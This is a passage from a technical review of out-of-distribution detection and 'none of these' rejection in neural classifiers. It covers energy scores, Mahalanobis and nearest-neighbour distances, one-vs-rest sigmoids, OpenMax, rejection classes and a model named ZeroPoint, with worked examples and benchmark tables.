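p(x, y) = exp(z_y(x)) / Z

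where Z is a constant that makes the total over all inputs and classes equal to one. Adding up the classes gives

p(x) = Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x)) / Z = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Dividing the first line by the second gives the ordinary softmax output. Z is the same for every input, so a detector can rank inputs by density without knowing Z. Under this interpretation, the familiar image in the example above is e^4.08, or about 59, times as probable as the house number.

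But ordinary training does not make this reading true. In the earlier example of two normal distributions centred at −1 and +1, using x and −x as logits gives the same class probabilities as using the exponents of the two bell curves. The two classifiers therefore have the same cross-entropy, but their energies are very different.

| x | Density of the data | Energy, logits x and −x | Energy, bell-curve logits |
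|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.242 | −0.69 | −0.19 |
| 1 | 0.226 | −1.13 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 0.027 | −3.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | −10.00 | 40.50 |

With the bell-curve logits, exp(−E) is proportional to the density. Energy from the linear logits falls as the data become rarer, so x = 10 looks like the most familiar input in the table. The linear logits also have no finite Z, because exp(x) + exp(−x) grows without limit in both directions.

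The objection that Marín raises to a threshold on the largest logit therefore applies to energy as well. Liu and colleagues do offer a reason to expect energy to be informative anyway, namely that cross-entropy lowers the energy of training examples. If the pushes from the loss acted directly on the logits, minus the energy would change at the rate

p_y − Σₖ pₖ²

For the cat with logits (2, 1, 0), this rate is 0.665 − 0.511 = +0.155, so the energy falls. If the animal is a toad, the rate is −0.42 and the energy rises. The sum of the squared probabilities never exceeds the top probability, so the energy does not rise when the correct class has the highest probability. Their claim therefore holds for most examples in a well-trained network, but it does not cover the energy of unfamiliar inputs.

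Cross-entropy's pushes on the logits also leave their mean unchanged. Energy falls because the largest logit rises above the mean, and ODIN, with its high temperature, measures this same gap. This may explain why the two did similarly well in Liu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, where the average FPR95 was 35.7% for ODIN and 33.0% for energy. Energy can also be given a temperature, as −T log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), but detection became worse as T rose from 1 to 1,000. At high T this expression is close to a constant minus the mean logit, so it keeps the mean, which cross-entropy does not train, and loses the differences between logits.

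Some researchers constrain the level of the logits during training. In a network that classifies the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, detectors often average each node's energy with those of its neighbours, so one extreme value can spoil several scores. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* proposes a remedy called NODESAFE, which, according to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), limits how much the length and sum of the logits vary between nodes. *TriScore* (2026) corrects a different offset after training. It subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy, because some classes get larger logits than others on familiar data regardless of the input.

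### Training a real density model

Grathwohl and colleagues trained a joint energy model (JEM) to maximise log p(y | x) + log p(x), so the level of the logits affects the loss, unlike in ordinary training. The first term is the usual cross-entropy objective. The second lowers the energy of training images and raises the energy of images that the model generates. To generate an image, the algorithm repeatedly changes the pixels to lower the energy, adding a little random noise at each step.

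If energy detects unfamiliar inputs because it measures density, JEM's density should be an especially good score. The table shows AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The last row comes from Liu and colleagues, who used a similar but not identical network.

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, MSP | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
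| Ordinary classifier, energy | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

On all three datasets, JEM's density was a worse score than both its own softmax confidence and the energy of a classifier that had never learned a density. JEM may have learned the density badly, but the comparison still suggests that energy works in ordinary classifiers for some reason other than measuring density. Models that calculate densities exactly can do far worse. Grathwohl and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.05 for one such model, Glow, because it gave nearly all images of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images.

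JEM was better calibrated than an ordinary network on CIFAR-100, but it was less accurate on CIFAR-10, at 92.9% compared with 95.8% for a standard network of the same family. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (Sustek, 2023) reports that standard JEM training is unstable and needs careful tuning and frequent restarts, because the generated images are often too poor to balance the real ones.

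### The familiarity hypothesis

A more plausible explanation, which does not require energy to be a density, is that networks respond weakly to unfamiliar images, as Pearce and colleagues described. If a lorry activates few of the features that a network has learned for cats, dogs and toads, all the logits tend to stay small and the energy stays high. According to the familiarity hypothesis, detectors based on logits detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of something new.

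The hypothesis also predicts mistakes by the detector. A cat half hidden behind a sofa shows fewer cat features, so the detector may reject it as unfamiliar. A photograph of a cat sitting on an unknown machine contains all the usual cat features, so the detector will probably accept it and miss the machine.

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) adds that the last layer hides some evidence of novelty. Each class has near-zero weights for many features, including ones that matter for other classes. An unfamiliar image may activate these features strongly without changing the class's logit much. For one ImageNet class, the mean logit was 8.96 for images of that class and 8.14 for the unknown images that the network most confidently assigned to it.

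COSTARR rescales the largest logit to between 0 and 1, then multiplies it by a measure of how closely the input's features match the average for the predicted class. The comparison uses the features both before and after multiplication by the class weights. The mean score for the same class was 0.647 for known images and 0.369 for unknown ones, a much clearer separation.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also dispute how general the weak response is. Some studies found shorter feature vectors for unknown images, but the paper that introduced PostMax, an earlier detector, found longer ones, and the pattern can differ between classes within a single network. A detector that treats short feature vectors as unfamiliar may therefore work on one network and fail on another.

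### Where energy fails

Energy cannot fall far below minus the largest logit, or rise above it. Since MSP lies between 1/K and 1, the identity gives

z_max ≤ −E(x) ≤ z_max + log K

If any logit grows without limit as an input moves away from the training data, the energy falls without limit and the input looks more and more familiar. In the earlier example of a ReLU network, the logits changed by 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 per unit of distance. At a distance of 50 they are 15, 5 and −10, and the energy is −15.0, lower than that of the familiar image in Liu and colleagues' example. If the slopes are −0.1, −0.3 and −0.6 instead, the energy at that distance is +5.0 and the input looks unfamiliar, even though its MSP is 0.99995. Energy therefore corrects softmax's mistake in directions where every logit falls, but not where a logit rises.

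*Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a related result for a last layer without constant terms. If the largest logit is positive, its share of minus the energy never decreases as the features are scaled up, and it approaches one. For the lorry with logits (2, −1, −1), this share is 95%. Multiplying the features by ten gives logits of (20, −10, −10) and a share of practically 100%, so the energy is almost exactly the largest logit with its sign reversed.

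Energy can also completely miss a difference between two inputs. Without constant terms, the logits are Wh, where h is the feature vector and W contains one row of weights for each class. A change δ to the features leaves every logit unchanged if Wδ = 0. Such changes form the null space of W, which has at least 502 dimensions in a network with 512 features and ten classes. Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2024) point out in *FEVER-OOD* that a familiar and an unfamiliar input can therefore have very different features and exactly the same energy. The same is true of MSP and the largest logit, which also depend only on the logits.

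Moving the features in some other directions changes the logits only slightly. A change of length d at right angles to the null space moves the logits by at least σd, where σ is the smallest non-zero singular value of W, but σ can be small. FEVER-OOD adds a penalty proportional to 1/σ to the loss, and places an extra linear layer before the last one to reduce the number of features.

Isaac-Medina and colleagues applied these changes to Dream-OOD, a method that trains on generated outlier images. On 100 ImageNet classes, average FPR95 fell from 40.0% to 35.9% and AUROC rose from 0.916 to 0.931. The gain is modest, perhaps because the extra layer has a null space of its own. Compressing 512 features to 64 leaves 448 directions that don't affect the new features, so the change helps only if training moves useful information out of those directions.

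### Scores that look at the features

Distance scores avoid this blind spot by using the features before the last layer turns them into logits. The table compares four common scores, including the maximum logit, which uses no distances but is the simplest alternative to energy. In every row except the first, a higher value means the input is less familiar.

| Score | Formula | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
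| Maximum logit | maxₖ (wₖ·h + bₖ) | Nothing extra |
| Mahalanobis distance | minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ) | The mean feature vector μₖ of each class and a shared covariance matrix Σ |
| Nearest neighbours | (1/k) Σᵢ ‖h − hᵢ‖, over the k nearest training examples | The feature vectors of the training set |
| ViM | αρ(h) + E(x), with ρ(h) = ‖h − Πh‖ | The main directions of the training features, and α |

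By the inequality above, the maximum logit can differ from minus the energy by at most log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes. When MSP is 0.99, the difference is 0.01. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) describes how the three scores treat the logits of the classes below the top one. Higher values for these logits make an input look more familiar under the energy score and less familiar under MSP, while the maximum logit ignores them. The three scores ranked differently on a ResNet, a MobileNet and a Swin Transformer, so no single treatment is best for every model.

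The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the nearest class mean, scaled by how much the training features vary in each direction. In the earlier example, a typical cat had a feature vector of length 10 along the "cat" direction, and the lorry had a component of 2 in that direction and 3.46 in a direction that affects no logit. Suppose the training features have a standard deviation of 2 along the "cat" direction and 0.5 along the other direction. The lorry's squared distance from the cat mean is then (8/2)² + (3.46/0.5)² ≈ 16 + 48 = 64. Three quarters of this comes from the direction that affects no logit and so has no effect on the energy score.

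This score assumes that every class forms a cloud of the same shape, and its results are uneven. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, its FPR95 was 39% on textures, compared with 79% for energy, but 91% on cropped scenes, compared with 35% for energy. The choice of layer also matters. Liu and colleagues used the features just before the last layer, and on CIFAR-10 the score's AUROC for textures was 0.973. Guglielmo and Masana tested a version that combines several hidden layers, and its AUROC was 0.992 for handwritten digits but 0.525, close to chance, for textures.

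The nearest-neighbour score does not require assuming a shape for the classes, but it requires storing the training features. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, with 512 features each, take 25.6 million numbers. ImageNet's 1.28 million images, with 2,048 features each, take 2.6 billion, or about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Every new input also requires a search through the stored features.

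ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits. It first finds the directions in which the training features vary most. In the formula, Πh is the part of the feature vector that lies in those directions, so ρ(h) is the length of what is left over, the residual. ViM multiplies this residual by a constant α and adds it to the softmax as one extra logit. The probability of the extra class is

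exp(αρ) / (exp(αρ) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αρ + E)))

so ranking inputs by this probability is the same as ranking them by αρ + E. The constant α is the average largest logit of the training images divided by their average residual. If these averages are 10 and 0.5, α is 20. The lorry's residual of 3.46 becomes an extra logit of 69, which overwhelms its ordinary logits of 2, −1 and −1.

### Earlier layers

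If the last layer discards useful information, earlier layers may contain more of it. Guglielmo and Masana calculated an energy from the outputs of every layer of a CIFAR-10 network. When they used the OOD test images to choose the best hidden layer, AUROC rose from 0.876 to 0.903 on near OOD and from 0.912 to 0.960 on far OOD.

A real detector could not choose its layer this way, and the best layer changed with the type of unfamiliar input. Some of the best layers gave lower energies to OOD images than to familiar ones, so a user would also need to know whether high or low energy indicated an OOD image. Guglielmo and Masana then combined the energies of all layers without using OOD images. The best of three combinations reached 0.851 on near OOD and 0.890 on far OOD, worse than ordinary energy. The hidden layers contain useful information, but these methods could not extract it without knowing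 which images were OOD.

### Distances from class prototypes

Distance scores can reject every input whose features are far from the training data, which energy cannot. Sharma and Mourya (2026), in *Beyond the Simplex*, study classifiers that assign each class a fixed point in feature space, called a prototype. The simplex in the title is one of prototypes at equal distances from each other, not the simplex of class probabilities. The classifier accepts an input if the following ratio is below a threshold θ:

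U = distance to the nearest prototype / average distance to the other prototypes

The ratio is zero at a prototype and approaches one far from all of them. With prototypes at −1 and +1, it is 9/11 = 0.82 at x = 10 and 999/1,001 = 0.998 at x = 1,000. Softmax applied to the same distances gives the nearer class a probability of 0.881 at both points. Sharma and Mourya prove that every accepted input lies within θA/(1 − θ) of some prototype, where A is the average distance from that prototype to the others. For θ = 0.2, that distance is a quarter of A.

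This guarantee did not produce a good detector. The researchers trained networks on four CIFAR-10 classes and used ten CIFAR-100 classes as unknowns. With learned prototypes, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.639, while nearest neighbours reached 0.826 on the same features. With 80 known and 20 unknown CIFAR-100 classes, the ratio's AUROC was 0.518, barely better than chance. On images of colon tissue, the ratio and nearest neighbours tied at about 0.82. These networks had only eight features, and the ratio might do better with more.

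The theorem's guarantee depends on distance in feature space, so it doesn't cover an unfamiliar image that the network places near a prototype. Pearce and colleagues measured this feature overlap, which particularly affects near-OOD inputs.

### Confident mistakes on similar classes

Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, tested such inputs. They trained classifiers on some bird species, aircraft variants or ImageNet classes, and used similar classes from the same datasets as unknowns. They then took only the unknown images that the classifier labelled with at least 0.9 confidence and counted how many each detector accepted.

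On aircraft, replacing a ResNet-50 with DINOv2, a stronger pretrained model, helped with the known classes but not with the confident unknowns. The share of known aircraft that the system accepted and labelled correctly rose from 20.4% to 66.7%, but the share of confident unknowns that the energy score accepted also rose, from 92.8% to 98.2%.

The table shows the share of confident unknowns that each method accepted at its usual threshold with DINOv2 features. The share of known images that the method rejected is in brackets.

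| Method | Birds | Aircraft | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 44.2% (23.8%) | 86.9% (47.5%) | 76.3% (26.3%) |
| Energy | 62.2% (14.5%) | 98.2% (22.1%) | 57.7% (16.4%) |
| ViM | 25.8% (39.1%) | 2.9% (83.7%) | 52.5% (13.0%) |
| EGUR-A | 19.8% (41.1%) | 7.1% (69.8%) | 33.6% (23.8%) |

The thresholds differ, so the rows are not directly comparable. ViM accepted few unknown aircraft because it rejected most aircraft, known or unknown. The measure also disadvantages MSP and similar scores, since it includes only unknowns with high softmax confidence.

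Chen and colleagues' method, EGUR-A, tests whether the predicted class specifically has enough support. It checks whether the input is close to training examples of that class, clearly farther from those of every other class, and surrounded by neighbours with the same label. It also compares the input's distances to the class averages. The weakest result determines the class's support, which EGUR-A then combines with a residual like ViM's. When Chen and colleagues set every method to reject the same share of known images, EGUR-A accepted the fewest unknown images with confident predictions on all three datasets. However, it did so while rejecting about 70% of the known aircraft, which would make it impractical for many uses.

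## How can “none of these” become a possible output?

With energy and distance scores, the classifier still divides its probability among cat, dog and toad, and a separate threshold on the score determines whether its answer is accepted. Other designs change the outputs so that every known class can score low at once. Some drop the requirement that the class probabilities add up to one. Others keep it but assign part of the probability to an extra "none of these" output.

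### One sigmoid for each class

A one-vs-rest classifier, also called one-vs-all, makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. It applies a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−zₖ)), to each logit separately, so the outputs can sum to any value between 0 and K. The table compares these outputs with softmax for three lists of logits from earlier examples.

| Logits | Softmax | Sigmoids |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 4, 4) | 0.965, 0.018, 0.018 | 0.9997, 0.982, 0.982 |
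| (2, 1, 0) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.881, 0.731, 0.5 |
| (−8, −12, −12) | 0.965, 0.018, 0.018 | 0.0003, 0.000006, 0.000006 |

The training loss for an example of class y adds up K separate losses, where σ is the sigmoid function:

L = −log σ(z_y) − Σⱼ≠y log(1 − σ(zⱼ))

The sigmoid loss pushes the correct logit up by 1 − σ(z_y) and every other logit down by its own sigmoid output. For a cat with logits (2, 1, 0), the pushes are +0.119, −0.731 and −0.5. They add up to −1.11, rather than zero as with softmax, so the sigmoid loss trains the overall level of the logits on familiar data.

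*DOC* (Shu, Xu and Liu, 2017) used this design to sort documents by topic. Its classifier rejects a document if every sigmoid output is below its class's threshold, and otherwise chooses the class with the highest output. The usual threshold of 0.5 is too lenient because training pushes a class's own examples towards large positive logits, and documents on new topics can fall between those logits and zero.

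Shu and colleagues therefore fit a threshold for each class. They treat the outputs for the class's training examples as the lower half of a bell curve centred at 1, and complete the curve by reflecting each output to the other side of 1. The threshold is three standard deviations below 1, or 0.5 if that is higher. For example, if three training examples of cats have outputs of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95, their reflections are 1.01, 1.03 and 1.05, the standard deviation is about 0.034 and the threshold is about 0.90.

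The models were trained on some of the topics in a dataset and tested on all of them. The table gives macro-F1 scores, which average F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, over the known topics and the rejection class. The next part explains OpenMax, a correction to softmax.

| Dataset | Topics known | OpenMax | Sigmoids, threshold 0.5 | Sigmoids, fitted thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
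| 20 newsgroups | 25% | 35.7 | 75.9 | 82.3 |
| 20 newsgroups | 50% | 59.9 | 84.0 | 85.2 |
| 20 newsgroups | 75% | 76.2 | 87.4 | 86.2 |
| Product reviews | 25% | 41.6 | 51.1 | 61.2 |
| Product reviews | 50% | 57.0 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| Product reviews | 75% | 64.2 | 66.2 | 66.6 |

The fitted thresholds made the biggest difference when most topics were new. The comparison with OpenMax is less informative because OpenMax was built for images, and Shu and colleagues ran it on text with its default settings. They also did not test softmax with a simple confidence threshold, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the sigmoids.

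Padhy and colleagues made that comparison on images. They also tested sigmoids whose logits are minus the distance to a learned class centre, a combination that gave a low score far from the data in the earlier one-dimensional example. The table shows AUROC with the largest output as the score.

| Training data | OOD images | Softmax | Sigmoids | Distance-based sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.733 | 0.845 | 0.681 |
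| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.703 | 0.893 | 0.619 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.800 | 0.802 | 0.767 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.642 | 0.670 | 0.597 |

Ordinary sigmoids helped a lot on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 gain may be partly due to an unusually weak softmax network. Grathwohl and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.93 for the softmax confidence of an ordinary classifier on the same two pairs of datasets, which are at least as good as the sigmoid scores here.

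The distance-based version had the lowest AUROC in every row. Padhy and colleagues found that it gave low confidence to unfamiliar images, but also to the familiar images that it misclassified. The misclassified images still count as familiar when AUROC is calculated, so this overlap lowers the score. A user who only wants the accepted answers to be right would not mind rejecting both groups, and the distance-based version did well when measured by the accuracy of its accepted answers. It was also the best calibrated of the four methods on corrupted CIFAR images. But it was hard to train on ImageNet's thousand classes, where it was less accurate than softmax.

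With ordinary logits, a sigmoid output can still be close to one far from the data, as in the earlier ReLU example, where two of the three outputs approached one. The classifier accepts a class everywhere on one side of a flat boundary in feature space, and raising the threshold only shifts that boundary. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 moves it from a logit of 0 to 2.2, but the top logit in that example is already 15 at a distance of 50.

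Sigmoids can also reject too much. Each one learns to separate one class from all the others, so it sees few positive examples and many negative ones. According to *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), this imbalance pulls the boundary towards the positive examples. A classifier that learned cats from photographs may therefore reject a sketch of a cat as unknown. The design is still used despite these problems. *OpenCML* (2025), for example, describes a text classifier that uses one sigmoid per class to find documents on unknown topics before learning those topics as new classes.

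### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, kept the trained softmax network and added an "unknown" class afterwards. Their method, OpenMax, moves part of the leading classes' logits to the unknown class when an input is too far from those classes' training examples. The preparation has two steps:

1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the training images that the network labelled correctly.
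2. Measure how far each of these images lies from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances. This distribution is a standard model for extreme values. Its cumulative probability, F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ), is close to 0 at ordinary distances and close to 1 beyond nearly all the training images.

Three more steps classify a new input:

1. Rank the classes by logit. Multiply the logit of the i-th class by ωᵢ = 1 − ((α − i)/α) F(dᵢ), where dᵢ is the input's distance from that class's average and α is the number of classes to correct.
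2. Add up everything that these multiplications removed, and use the sum as the logit of the unknown class.
3. Apply softmax to all K + 1 logits. Reject the input if the unknown class wins or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

The printed algorithm has 1 − F(d) instead of F(d), which would take the most away from the most typical inputs. The formula above follows the explanation in the paper's text.

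Suppose a classifier gives an image of a lorry logits of 10, 5 and 0 for cat, dog and toad. Softmax then gives "cat" a probability of 0.993. With α = 3, the factors (α − i)/α are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If the lorry is far from both the cat and the dog averages, with F = 0.9 for each, the logits become 4, 3.5 and 0, and the 7.5 removed from them becomes the logit of the unknown class. The unknown class then has a probability of 0.953, and "cat" has 0.029. A real cat with the same original logits might have F = 0.05 for "cat" and F = 1 for "dog". The logits would then become 9.67, 3.33 and 0, with 2 for the unknown class, and "cat" would have a probability of 0.998.

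Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet with 50,000 ImageNet images, 15,000 photographs from 360 other classes, and 15,000 fooling images made by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It was especially good at rejecting fooling images, because a search that raises one class's score usually leaves the scores of related classes wrong. A photograph of a real hammerhead shark, for example, also gets high logits for other sharks and for whales, and a fooling image would have to reproduce that whole pattern.

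OpenMax is weak on near-OOD inputs because they produce much the same activation pattern as the known classes. Bendale and Boult say that it will probably accept a shark of an unlisted species, for example. They also used some images of unknown classes to choose the method's settings. Shu and colleagues consider this a weakness because the right settings may depend on the kind of unknown input.

OpenMax measures distances between logit vectors, so it cannot separate two inputs that have different features but the same logits. These distances also depend on the common level of the logits, which softmax training does not constrain. For example, adding 16 to each of three logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but moves the logit vector by 27.7. OpenMax therefore relies on the common level being meaningful, even though softmax discards it.

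Researchers still use the method. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) applies it to plankton images. In *OSR* (2026), Peng, Gunamardi and colleagues reverse the operation. When a category no longer exists, they remove it from a trained classifier's output and share its probability among the remaining classes.

### A rejection class trained on outliers

A network can also learn the extra class directly. The developer adds one more logit, collects examples that belong to none of the known classes, and trains with ordinary cross-entropy on K + 1 classes. Object detectors routinely do this with a "background" class for parts of an image that contain nothing of interest.

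If a lorry in the outlier data has logits of (2, 1, 0) and the rejection class has a logit of 0, the probabilities are 0.610, 0.225, 0.083 and 0.083. Training pushes the rejection logit up by 0.917 and the others down by 0.610, 0.225 and 0.083. These pushes still add up to zero, so training does not fix the common level of the logits. This does no harm here, because the classifier rejects an input by comparing the rejection logit with the others, and adding the same amount to every logit does not affect the comparison.

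How well a rejection class works depends heavily on the outliers used to train it. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, distinguish unknown classes that appear in training from those that appear only later. They trained a network on handwritten digits with Latin letters as the rejection class, then gave it characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Most of these characters fell in the rejection region, but many landed among the digits, and some got high probabilities for a digit.

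Dhamija and colleagues blame the shortcomings of an extra "unknown" output on the requirement that all unknown inputs share one region of feature space. A digit classifier, for example, must map the letters O and K to the same region, even though O looks like a zero and K does not. The researchers' alternative has no extra output. It trains the network to give every outlier uniform probabilities, as outlier exposure does, and adds the Objectosphere loss, which pulls the feature vectors of outliers towards zero and pushes those of known examples beyond a minimum length.

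In a last layer without constant terms, a feature vector of zero gives every class a logit of zero and therefore equal probabilities. Feature vectors at right angles to all the class weights also give equal logits, but a small step away from a long vector of this kind can change the probabilities sharply, so zero is a more stable target. Outliers can still somewhat resemble a known class, provided that the network's response to them is weak. In the digit experiment, training towards zero separated Devanagari characters from digits much more clearly than the rejection class did. The loss strengthens the tendency of trained networks to respond weakly to unfamiliar inputs, but training still requires a collection of outliers.

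### A constant in the denominator

A rejection logit does not have to depend on the input. If it is the same for every input, softmax becomes

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (C + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

p(none) = C / (C + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

where C is a positive constant. With C = 1, the logits (8, 4, 4) give "none" a probability of 0.0003, and the logits (−8, −12, −12) give it 0.9997. "None" is the most probable answer when every logit is below log C.

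Dhamija and colleagues trace this idea to early work by Matan and colleagues, who wrote the constant as exp(α) and also read it as "none of the above". In a 2025 report from the University of Texas at El Paso, Nguyen, Kreinovich and colleagues, in *How to Generalize Softmax*, ask whether any other formula would do. Their example is a self-driving car that matches each object in view with one it saw a moment earlier, and must recognise when a new car has entered the junction. They require four properties:

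- Small changes in the scores cause only small changes in the probabilities.
- The order of the classes does not matter.
- If some classes turn out to be impossible, rescaling the remaining probabilities gives the same result as starting again with the remaining scores.
- The probability of "none" is always above zero.

The proof starts by removing every class except one. By the third property, the ratio of that class's probability to the probability of "none" must stay the same, so it can depend only on that class's own score x. By the second property, the same function f(x) must give this ratio for every class. Since all the probabilities add up to one,

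p(none) = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ f(xⱼ)) and pₖ = f(xₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ f(xⱼ))

Finally, the formula must agree with softmax when the object certainly belongs to a known class. This forces f to be an exponential times a constant, and dividing through by that constant gives the formula with C. As C approaches zero, the formula becomes ordinary softmax.

The report is theoretical and includes no experiments with any value of C. It derives the formula from Bayes' rule by assuming that an object from no known class is equally likely to produce any combination of scores. This assumption does not hold for trained networks, which usually give unfamiliar photographs smaller logits than familiar ones.

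The probability of "none" is 1 / (1 + exp(−E − log C)), where E is the energy score. If a developer adds the constant C to a finished classifier, this probability therefore ranks inputs exactly as energy does. If C is present during training, a cat with logits (2, 1, 0) and C = 1 produces pushes of +0.390, −0.225 and −0.083 on the three logits, which add up to +0.083, the probability of "none". The loss therefore raises the overall level of the logits on familiar examples until "none" becomes improbable. It has no corresponding effect on unfamiliar inputs unless the training data include some labelled "none".

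### ZeroPoint's fixed zero

Marín combines a fixed reference with training on such examples. ZeroPoint, a model from November 2026, reads a text and chooses from a list of options supplied with it, such as the queues a company could send a support ticket to. Sometimes the right queue is missing from the list.

A small language encoder processes the text and all the options together and gives each option a nonnegative depth a, which is larger for a better fit. The option's energy is −a, and the energy of "none" is zero for every input. Adding a constant to all the energies would move "none" away from zero, so their overall level is no longer arbitrary. An older face detector similarly gave "not a face" a fixed energy, but compared it with only one alternative.

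The model turns depths into probabilities by giving each answer a weight and dividing by the total:

weight of an option = exp(a/T) − 1

weight of "none" = exp(b)

T and b are learned numbers that are the same for every input. In the released model, T is 0.258 and b is 4.52, which gives "none" a weight of about 92. Suppose three options have depths of 1.5, 0.2 and 0. Their weights are 334, 1.2 and 0, so their probabilities are 0.782, 0.003 and 0, and "none" gets the remaining 0.215.

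Because one is subtracted from exp(a/T), an option of zero depth has zero weight, and adding it to the list changes no other probability. Without the subtraction, its weight would be one, and a long list of irrelevant options would take probability away from "none". The table shows this effect for lists on which nothing fits, using the released values of T and b. A depth of 0.037 is the median Marín measured in such cases.

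| Number of options | P(none), depth 0, exp(a/T) − 1 | P(none), depth 0, exp(a/T) | P(none), depth 0.037, exp(a/T) − 1 | P(none), depth 0.037, exp(a/T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.958 | 0.993 | 0.952 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.821 | 0.967 | 0.799 |
| 150 | 1 | 0.380 | 0.799 | 0.347 |

For fixed depths, these weights have all four properties that Nguyen, Kreinovich and colleagues require, with f(a) = (exp(a/T) − 1)/exp(b). Their only loss is agreement with softmax, and the difference is small when the options are deep.

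In practice the protection is incomplete, because the encoder's last step always produces a depth slightly above zero. In 22% of the cases with no correct option, the options' combined weight exceeded that of "none". On one set of everyday requests, this share rose from 6% with 20 options to 74% with 150.

Over the same range, the share of correct decisions fell from 90.5% to 68.2%. The accumulated weight of shallow options, to which Marín attributes the fall, cannot be the direct cause, because ZeroPoint returns the single most probable answer. It therefore chooses "none" whenever every depth is at most T log(1 + exp(b)), or about 1.17, however many options there are. In a longer list, more options have a chance to exceed this threshold, and the right one is harder to pick out. The model ranked the right option first in 83.0% of cases with 150 options, compared with 95.3% with 20. It also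 reads long lists in blocks of 20, so it does not directly compare options in different blocks.

### Which part of ZeroPoint helps?

In 30% of the 76,211 training lists, Marín had removed the right option and made "none" the correct answer. Because the energy of "none" is fixed, the model can learn from these lists only by adjusting b or making every option shallower.

To find out how much the formula matters, Marín froze the encoder and trained several output layers on its features. The table shows averages over eight tests with 7,537 cases in total. A decision is correct if the model picks the right option, or picks "none" when there is no right option. For AUROC and FPR95, lists without a right option count as OOD inputs. The silent mistake rate is the share of cases without a right option in which the model still chooses one with a probability of at least 0.9.

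| Output layer | Correct decisions | AUROC | FPR95 | Silent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed zero, exp(a/T) − 1 | 69.7% | 0.861 | 48.3% | 5.2% |
| Fixed weight for "none", exp(a/T) | 69.2% | 0.850 | 63.5% | 5.8% |
| Learned rejection class | 69.6% | 0.859 | 50.3% | 3.9% |
| Softmax with a threshold | 61.3% | 0.711 | 84.9% | 28.9% |

Softmax did far worse than the others, but it was also the only one not trained on lists without a right option, so its result combines the effects of the formula and the training data. The three layers trained on such lists differ by at most half a percentage point in correct decisions, and Marín concludes that these examples account for most of the benefit. The results fit that conclusion, although a cleaner test would also have trained softmax to give equal probabilities to all options on the same lists, as outlier exposure does.

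The fixed zero was slightly better than a learned rejection class at separating lists that contain a right option from lists that don't, but the rejection class made fewer silent mistakes. Subtracting one lowered FPR95 by 15 points but hardly changed the share of correct decisions. The formula predicts this, because the depth at which an option beats "none" would still be about 1.17 without the subtraction. The subtraction therefore changes the probability of "none" much more than it changes the chosen answer.

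The released encoder may favour the fixed zero, since Marín trained it with that formula. With the original encoder, before this training, 44.7% of decisions were correct using the fixed zero, 43.8% using the rejection class and 38.9% using softmax. Subtracting one made almost no difference with that encoder.

The fixed zero had a larger advantage in an earlier prototype with a different encoder. On support tickets, it separated lists that contained the right queue from lists that did not with an AUROC of 0.679, compared with 0.599 for a learned rejection class. For queues that had never been missing in training, the figures were 0.672 and 0.472. The rejection class had apparently learned which queues tend to be missing, which did not help with new ones. However, the prototype chose "none" too often to be usable, including for 69% of the tickets whose right queue was listed.

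The prototype also shows that "none of these options fits" is a different judgement from "this text is unlike the training data". The fixed zero distinguished film reviews and newsgroup posts from tickets with an AUROC of only 0.612, while the Mahalanobis distance separated them perfectly.

### Comparison with larger models

Marín compared ZeroPoint with other models on 900 cases, half of which had no right option. One of the three tests used tickets whose correct queue was missing from the list, leaving several plausible wrong answers. The larger models received "None of these" as an extra option. For the Claude and GPT models, the count of silent mistakes depends on the confidence the model states in its answer, and there is no ranking because they do not return a score for every option.

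| Model | Correct decisions | Right option ranked first | Silent mistakes, all tests | Silent mistakes, missing queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroPoint | 53.6% | 43.8% | 7.8% | 18.7% |
| Strands Decider 2B | 58.6% | 58.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clef-flash | 53.3% | 56.2% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Laya | 49.9% | 55.6% | 4.9% | 0.7% |
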